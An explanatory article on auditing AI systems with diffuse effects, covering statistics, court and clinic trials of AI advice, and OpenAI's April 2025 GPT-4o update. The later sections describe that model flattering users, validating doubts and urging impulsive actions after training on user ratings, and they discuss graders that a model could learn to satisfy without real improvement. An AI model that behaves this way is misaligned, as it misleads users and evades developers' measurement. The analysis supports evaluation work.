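# Auditing AI systems whose effects are spread across many human interactions

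## What an audit needs, and what is missing when an AI works through people

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system against stated criteria. Either the developer or an independent party can conduct one. The method comes from social-science studies of discrimination, and researchers have used it for more than a decade on search engines, hiring tools, face recognition and online advertising.

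Chatbots and AI assistants are harder to audit. They give advice, answer questions and keep people company, so they affect the world mostly through what those people then believe and do. A reply that shifts a reader's view very slightly will pass any reasonable inspection, and so will a style of reply that seriously harms one user in a hundred thousand. Across many millions of users, either could add up to a large effect. This is called a *diffuse effect*, meaning one made up of many small or rare changes in different people, none of which is enough on its own to identify the cause.

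### The four parts of an audit

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case where the method worked well. In 2015 researchers built AdFisher, a tool to check Google's advertising for bias. It ran fake accounts, known as sock puppets, that behaved identically online but had different settings. Accounts registered as male received more ads for high-paying jobs.

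That study had the four things an audit relies on: an object to examine (Google's ad targeting), observable behaviour (the ads), a standard (men and women should get the same job ads) and a comparison (accounts alike in everything but the gender setting). All four are harder to establish with a chatbot.

It can be hard to decide what exactly to audit. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation supplies the language model, another hosts it, a client developer adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the user's own history personalises the answers. They argue that most audits test either the model alone or the finished product without looking inside it, and so miss how these parts interact. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered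 Auditing*, points out that a system that adapts to each user behaves differently for different users. An auditor who tests it with a new account may therefore see behaviour that no regular user sees.

Evidence of a system's observable behaviour is easier to obtain. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can freely query the system and record its answers without seeing its inner workings. They argue this partly because the auditor can attribute those answers to the system with certainty. That is true, but black-box access does not let the auditor observe the people who read the answers.

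An audit's verdict can depend on the standard it uses. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted that defendants would reoffend. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same risk for every group. Each side was right by its own definition of fairness. The paper adds that safety is less well defined than fairness, and influence on people is probably less well defined than either. There is no agreed limit on how far an assistant may move its users' politics, or their opinion of their friends, before an auditor should object.

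Finally, an audit needs a comparison. An auditor can send an AI system the same prompt twice with one word changed, but nobody can live the same month both with and without a chatbot. An auditor of effects on people therefore always has to estimate the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system or with a different version of it.

### From an output to an outcome

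*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account and adapts to the explanations the user accepts. The paper does not claim that this happens in every system. Extending the example a few steps gives a chain of four stages.

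| Stage | In the example | What can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A sympathetic reply that takes the user's side | Output tests |
| Belief | The user trusts friends less | Surveys of users |
| Action | The user stops calling them | Diaries, follow-up interviews, logs of behaviour |
| Social outcome | More people have few close friends | Measurements of whole populations |

An *output test* scores a system's answers to chosen prompts without observing what people do afterwards, so it covers only the top row of the table. Longer tests have the same limit. Li and colleagues note that a test may contain several turns of conversation and still label only the final answer. Simulated users do not solve the problem either, because a program that plays a distressed person can show how the assistant responds to distress but cannot be harmed by the response.

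For many harms, auditors need only the top row, the system's output. Lam and colleagues observe that auditors reasonably stop there when the output alone amounts to serious harm, as when an ad system lets employers exclude people illegally. Auditors can't stop there when effects are diffuse, and the usual definition of an audit obscures this problem. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, researchers commonly define algorithmic audits by the negative impacts that systems may have on people's rights and interests. Yet the usual procedure is to record what a platform serves to bots or volunteers, which doesn't measure those impacts.

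Effects also tend to shrink between the conversation and the action. Suppose a chatbot changes the minds of 5% of a million users, and one in ten of those acts on the change. That makes 5,000 actions scattered among a million people, many of whom had other reasons to do the same thing.

### Why accumulated harm is hard to see

Li and colleagues give three reasons why harms that build up slowly get less attention than they may deserve: observability, attribution and measurement.

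On observability, they argue that an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, while a gradual loss of confidence or growing reliance on an assistant leaves no such record. User complaints will not provide the missing evidence. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that ordinary users often catch faults that expert auditors miss. But this works best when the fault is visible on the screen, and someone whose opinions have drifted a little over six months has no visible fault to report.

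It is hard to tell which harms an assistant caused, because people bring their own troubles to the conversation. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or isolation may have driven the user to the assistant, or both. Drug-safety researchers call this problem confounding by indication. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of antidepressants. Severe depression can cause suicidal thoughts, and it also makes a prescription more likely, so the drugs can look like the cause of the thoughts even when they are not.

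An output test has a target behaviour and a repeatable score. Anyone who studies users must first decide what to measure, for how long, against what baseline, and how much change matters. An average may hide a subgroup that fared badly, but searching through subgroups until one looks bad is likely to produce false alarms.

These difficulties explain how a real harm could go unnoticed, but they are not evidence that one exists, because they would be just as great if the true effect were zero. Li and colleagues argue a position and report no new experiment. They defend one narrow claim most firmly, that finding no unacceptable response in a sample of outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. They also insist that a change in a user is not in itself a harm. Advice is supposed to change what people think and do, and a person may come away from an assistant more confident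 or less lonely. An auditor therefore has to name the adverse outcome in advance and say why it is adverse. Li and colleagues expect the main objection to be that long studies cost money and delay useful products. They reply that the evidence required should depend on the claim, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less than a permanent personal adviser. That seems right, though it leaves open who decides what a product is for.

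The idea that AI risk can accumulate comes from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite. The paper distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from a possible abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience over time, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each look minor but together change the climate.

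Kasirzadeh writes about existential catastrophe, using an imagined scenario set in 2040. Li and colleagues keep the idea of accumulation but don't require it to end in collapse. Kasirzadeh's version has a gap for auditors because the danger lies in crossing a critical threshold, and she leaves setting thresholds to other work. Without a threshold, nobody can tell how close a measured drift is to becoming dangerous.

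### Auditing the users as well as the system

Methods for the lower rows of the table are immature. Vadlamani and colleagues write that audits of how people respond to AI have no good benchmarks, and that it is unclear where to start. But Lam and colleagues do have a design, the *sociotechnical audit*, which has two parts. In the algorithm audit, researchers vary the system's inputs and record its outputs. In the user audit, they vary what the system shows people and record how people respond.

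Lam and colleagues tried the method on targeted advertising. For two weeks, 244 paid participants browsed the web with an extension that collected the ads they saw, more than 500,000 in total. In the first week, the extension only recorded ads. In the second, the researchers paired participants at random and swapped their ads, so each person saw the ads aimed at the other. People's own ads did better throughout on every measure, including clicks, recognition and stated interest. But the partner's ads scored higher at the end of the second week than before the swap, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people were getting used to them. If so, part of the apparent success of targeting comes from repeated exposure.

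An audit of the ad system alone could not have found that. The evidence is still weak, because the swap lasted only one week and the researchers swapped everyone's ads, so no control group saw its usual ads during that week. The design suits outsiders because an extension can alter a web page without the platform's cooperation. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) took the same approach to news on Twitter/X. However, the extension cannot collect data from phones, which is a serious gap for products used mainly on phones.

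Companies routinely run *A/B tests*, which are close to user audits. A company gives randomly chosen groups of its users different versions of a product, usually for a short time, and scores the versions on ratings or usage. Lam and colleagues stress that the purpose is to find the more successful version by a measure fixed in advance. A chatbot prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, might win such a test easily.

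### Small shifts in many people

An A/B test is a *randomised experiment*, the standard way to estimate a counterfactual. Chance decides which version each person gets, so the version is the only systematic difference between the groups. Lonely people, heavy users and people going through a divorce end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as do people with traits that nobody thought to measure.

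Hammad and colleagues warn that random assignment can produce unbalanced groups by bad luck when samples are small, and that groups can become unbalanced if people drop out of one faster than the other. Random assignment also helps establish only the effects of what was randomly assigned. If researchers assign people to a chatbot at random but let them choose how many hours to spend on it, a link between hours and loneliness is as doubtful as it would be without the experiment. The comparison between groups also becomes less clear when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which statisticians call *interference*.

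Researchers often state the size of an effect in *standard deviations* (SD), which measure how much people's scores vary. If a loneliness questionnaire is scored from 0 to 100, and the scores form a bell curve with about two-thirds of people within 20 points of the average, the SD is 20. An effect of 0.3 SD is then 6 points, and an effect of 0.03 SD is 0.6 points, which no individual would notice.

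*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention researchers aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (the significance level). For those settings Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a formula short enough to memorise:

n ≈ 16 s² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, s is the standard deviation and d is the difference the study should be able to detect. If d is measured in standard deviations, the formula becomes n = 16/d².

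The 16 comes from a power calculation. The gap between two group averages varies by chance from one sample to the next, with a typical size of √(2/n) SD. For 80% of studies to pass the 5% threshold, the true effect has to be 2.8 times that size (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives about 15.7/d², which rounds to 16/d².

For an effect of 0.3 SD, this comes to about 175 people per group, which a university team can manage. For 0.03 SD, it comes to about 17,500, because an effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 393 per group for 0.2 SD.

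These numbers explain much of the difficulty with the chain from output to outcome. Suppose an assistant shifts a belief by 0.3 SD, and this changes behaviour by 0.03 SD. An experiment with 175 people per group will probably detect the change in belief, but its power to detect the change in behaviour is about 6%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate.

Yet 0.03 SD may matter a good deal. If everyone on a bell curve moves up by that amount, the share of people more than 2 SD above the old average rises from 2.28% to 2.44%, which is roughly 170,000 more people among 100 million users.

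An experiment of ordinary size, with 175 people per group and an estimate near zero, rules out only effects larger than about 0.2 SD. Who benefits from the uncertainty about smaller effects depends on the audit's default hypothesis. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare this default to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the product is presumed harmless, a small study protects it. If the developer has to show that any effect is below a stated limit, the developer needs the enormous sample.

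### Rare harms to a few people

A diffuse effect can also be severe harm to very few users while the rest are unaffected. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations will see one such case on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The tester would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

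When a medical trial finds no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using the rule of three to estimate how common the effect could still be. If none of n participants had the side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. By the same rule, 1,000 test conversations without a disaster are compatible with a rate of 3 disasters per 1,000. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 disasters daily. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a tester needs 3 million conversations without a disaster.

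Even then, the calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the tester can recognize a bad case on sight. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients before trusting a finding of no harm. Chatbot tests are often weak in both respects. If the harm comes from what a user does the following week, every transcript may look fine, and finding no bad cases in 3 million transcripts is then no better evidence of safety than finding none in 1,000.

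Randomised experiments can follow people into the following week, but they also struggle to detect rare events. Suppose a misfortune happens to 1 person in 1,000 anyway, and a chatbot doubles that rate. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, an experiment needs about 23,500 people in each group to detect the doubling. An experiment that tracks only average well-being needs far more. If well-being falls by 2 standard deviations (SD) for one user in 1,000 and stays the same for everyone else, the average drops by 0.002 SD, and Lehr's formula gives a sample size of 4 million people per group.

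## AI advice to judges and doctors

The effect of an AI system on people is easiest to measure when the system advises one professional whose decision is recorded. Courts record bail decisions, and clinics record diagnoses and prescriptions. An auditor can compare the decisions professionals make with and without the advice, which is one step closer to measuring outcomes than testing the system's output alone.

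Accurate advice may not lead to better decisions. Suppose a doctor judges 80 of 100 patients correctly, an AI tool judges 90 correctly, and the two never err on the same patient. A doctor who ignores the tool gets 80 right, and one who always follows it gets 90. A doctor who follows it only when it is right gets all 100, but one who follows it only when it is wrong gets 70. Testing the tool on its own would show its 90 correct judgments, but not how many patients the doctor would judge correctly when using it.

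*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which pools the results of earlier experiments, found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. A follow-up, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), stresses that people get better at judging when advice is right if they learn the correct answer after each case.

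### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a risk score changes that decision.

The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is far simpler than a chatbot. A formula uses the person's age and criminal history, but not their race or gender, to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail.

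A court clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff gave the judge a printout with the ratings and the recommendation if the last digit was even, and no printout if it was odd. Prosecutors could not see the case numbers in advance, so they could not steer a case into either group, and the assignment was close to random. Staff calculated the score for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

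The experiment enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases enrolled, with a year of follow-up.

The printout hardly changed the overall rates. Judges gave signature bonds to 74.8% of people without it and 74.4% with it. The share who later missed a court date was 29.3% without it and 29.7% with it, and the share who committed a new crime was 28.0% without it and 27.3% with it.

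However, judges moved somewhat towards the recommendation when they saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same experiment. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25% when they had. The number of cash bail decisions stayed almost the same, so seeing the recommendation seems to have mainly changed which defendants had to pay, rather than how many.

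Imai and colleagues also found signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk ratings. They call this evidence suggestive, and the sample included only 400 women, so the difference may be due to chance.

### The outcomes nobody sees

To tell whether the changed decisions were better, an auditor has to know which decisions were mistakes. The court can see the mistake when a judge grants a signature bond and a new arrest follows, but not when a judge demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, because nobody knows what that person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. It also deprives judges of feedback, since they never find out whether the cash they demanded was necessary.

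Randomising the advice gets around much of the problem. Because chance decided when the judge saw the score, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of them receive one, and the court can count them. Call their share R. The others face needless cash bail, and their share, N, is hidden. Since R + N is the same in both groups:

N (with score) − N (without score) = R (without score) − R (with score)

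The auditor never learns how many people faced needless bail in either group, but does learn the difference, which is enough to compare error rates. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes give these figures per 1,000 people:

| Decision and what followed | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
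| Cash bail (behaviour on a signature bond unknown) | 252 | 256 |

With the score, 11 fewer people per 1,000 committed a new crime after a signature bond. Also, 7 more people per 1,000 got a signature bond and committed no new crime, which implies that 7 fewer faced needless cash bail. In total, there were about 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000. But the margin of error on this simple calculation is about 73 in either direction, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 90 fewer mistakes to 55 more.

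Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the arrestees' backgrounds and also find no significant change. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the raw counts are a reason for more caution. Seeing the score raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. If the score had no other influence, and every changed decision corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by the same amount. Based on the raw counts, an experiment of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop that large. The result rules out a dramatic improvement, but not a modest gain or loss.

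The method also requires that the score affect arrestees only through the judge's decision. The comparison fails if a judge tells arrestees their scores and this changes their behavior. Cases could also interfere with one another, because a judge who sees the score in half of them may start to apply its logic to the other half. This would make the groups look more alike than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make interference less likely, and they cite checks in the earlier paper that found no sign of it.

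The analysis also defines "mistake" in a way that counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would have paid the bail and committed the same crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that a fuller definition would need stronger assumptions.

No group in the experiment had its bail set by the score alone, but the researchers could still estimate the results of doing so because they knew what the score recommended in every case. In most of the disagreements, the judge had granted a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, so the court could see what the person then did. Where the judge had required cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond, the outcome was missing, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results that the missing outcomes could have produced.

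Even allowing for that range, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail significantly more often than the judges' decisions did. The score recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while judges required it from about 25%. Whether the score was worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With new crimes as the outcome, the judges' decisions were better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better. Llama 3, a language model, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts, but it is an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

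### How the effect faded in Kentucky

The Dane County results come from the first year of cases, and judges' habits can change over time. In Kentucky, the best-known example, a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than one million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

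According to figures from Stevenson's study reported in The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. An auditor who measured only the first months would have reported an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained five years later.

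Kentucky did not randomise anything, so other changes in its courts could explain part of the rise or the fall. Its comparison over time is therefore weaker evidence of cause than the Dane County experiment, but it covered enough years to show the reversal, which a trial lasting a few months would have missed.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. In 2025 Penda introduced a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the medical record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they don't have to change their decision.

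Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between late January and mid-April. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic, giving 57 the tool and leaving 49 without it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups it describes add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. This gave the researchers a baseline for how often problems went uncorrected without a warning.

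A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

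Results had been weaker in the first month. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower among clinicians with the tool, but chance could explain both differences. These clinicians also left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those without the tool. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and telling them how they ranked against their colleagues in dealing with red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among those without it. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda's engineers had also made the tool faster and refined its instructions. Still, a test of GPT-4o's medical knowledge could not have predicted the difference between February and March.

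Clinicians using the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall among colleagues without the tool. The influence of the advice grew over time in Nairobi, whereas it had weakened in Kentucky, but the Nairobi study lasted only 11 weeks and Penda's managers were pushing for the change.

The main weakness is that the panel graded the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study those with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Fuller notes can't easily explain the whole reduction, because the panel also found fewer wrong prescriptions. But this is a general problem for audits that rely on records,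 because an AI system that helps write the records can get a better grade without improving the work they describe.

The doctors on the panel also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of them scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel did not know who had the tool, so this disagreement should not favour either group, but it makes "error" a rather loose measure. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

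The benefit to patients is less clear. In a follow-up call about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 39% of patients answered the call. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the treatment they wanted.

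### A later trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health at 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

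Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the other group, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the tool group, and at another only 90 of 675 were. The study by Korom and colleagues had less of this imbalance because Penda split the clinicians within each clinic.

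The trial's planners aimed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients in each group, using the planners' own allowance for how similar results tend to be among patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

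Agweyu and colleagues also examined whether clinicians followed the advice. In another review, of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Although much of the advice never reached the patient, independent reviewers again rated the tool group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

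Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Unlike the earlier study, it added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after that study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult already and may have kept what they had learned. The two-week follow-up may also have been too short to show the harm from some missed diagnoses. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the child home, the visit might easily have counted as a success after 14 days.

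### What the method needs

All these studies depended on an institution that could withhold the advice or record what happened before it arrived. They also needed a log of decisions, a definition of error and an outcome that someone could check. The Dane County court had the log and could check new arrests, but half of its errors could not be observed, and the researchers could estimate only the difference between groups. In Nairobi, the tool had altered the log, doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, and the health outcome was too rare to assess in a trial of nearly 10,000 patients.

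Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or a marriage is much harder to study than a judge or doctor who gets AI advice. There is no official record of the decision, and it may come months later, after the chatbot has also influenced the person's conversations with friends. No panel could determine which choice was the mistake. Random assignment is still easy, since companies already run A/B tests on their chatbots, but those tests mostly record what people do in the app, and users make these decisions elsewhere.

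## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI ran an A/B test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in the test liked the new version, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Within days the company withdrew it because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from 2 May, describes the checks the update went through and why none of them stopped it.

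The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI reports that the new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who, as a joke, pitched the chatbot a cafe that would serve soggy cereal. Its answer was that the plan had potential.

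Staff spent two days watching early usage and feedback. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How the flattery got in

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

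The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal, but 3 points higher on user ratings. Training then favours flattery once user ratings make up more than a quarter of the total weight. A change that raises their share from 15% to 22% does no visible damage, nor does a different change of the same size. Together, the two changes raise the share to 29%, and the model learns to flatter.

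The risk was already known. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival developer, of preference models, which predict what replies people will like. The models often rated a well-written sycophantic answer above an accurate one that contradicted the user.

OpenAI tested the update's components separately, which helps explain how the problem arose. But it also tested the combined model, so separate testing doesn't explain why the problem reached the public.

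### What each check measured

The offline evaluations tested the model's outputs in mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was technically possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

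The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A user who shares a bad business plan is not malicious, and praising the plan breaks no safety rule. OpenAI had some tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

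OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies people preferred, and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Only the least formal check picked up the problem. Before each release, experienced staff talk to the model at length to judge how it behaves, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were concerned about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's managers had good scores and happy users,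 and they chose to launch despite the testers' subjective impression.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, says OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. In hindsight, that is hard to dispute. But one correct warning is weak evidence that the testers are reliable, because they may also object to many models that turn out fine. If they object to every second release, for example, a manager who ignores them will usually be right. OpenAI has not published how often they raise such false alarms.

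OpenAI had all four parts of an audit: a model to examine, replies to read, a comparison group still using the old version, and a written standard (its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy). But it never measured whether the new model met that standard.

### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

A larger test can show more reliably which version users prefer, but not whether that version is good for them. Suppose 54% of users prefer the flattering version in side-by-side comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the result could be due to chance. With 10,000, the margin is about 1 point, and the company can be almost certain that users prefer the flattering version.

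The result of an approval test generally differs from the true benefit to users, partly by chance and partly because what people like at the time differs from what serves them. A larger sample reduces the error from chance but leaves the other error unchanged. When users enjoy something that harms them, a larger test therefore only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

Adding return visits as a second measure doesn't help much either, because they are likely to be biased in the same direction. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot comes back more often. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to say they would use it again.

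The A/B test was also weak here because it judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had partly trained it on. A good score showed that the training had worked, but could not independently confirm that OpenAI had chosen the right training goal.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users tire of after a week, but not with an assistant that encourages a user's delusion for a year while the user remains satisfied.

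OpenAI has published no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot tell why the test users approved of a model that drew so many complaints within two days of its release. Most people may have liked it, with the complaints coming from a vocal minority. Or people may find flattery pleasant in a single reply but absurd once they compare screenshots and see that the model praises everyone extravagantly.

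The randomised design was sound. OpenAI could have classified a sample of replies from both groups and compared how often each model flattered its users. This would have caught the fault in the replies without extra users. OpenAI could also have surveyed both groups weeks later about decisions they had made, but detecting any effect on decisions would probably have taken a much larger and longer test.

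### What OpenAI promised and what it measures now

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which users could opt to try some models early and report problems.

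Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, known as GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic. The company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

By August, OpenAI had a measure of sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, gives scores on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI also examined a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not have this comparison in April. The card gives only the relative fall, so a reader cannot work out how many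 sycophantic replies remained.

The measure may also not be fully independent, because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, makes this objection. It accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that flattery users fail to notice could be more dangerous. Using fresh conversations from an A/B test protects against a model that has merely learned the test prompts, but not against a grader that misses some kinds of flattery.

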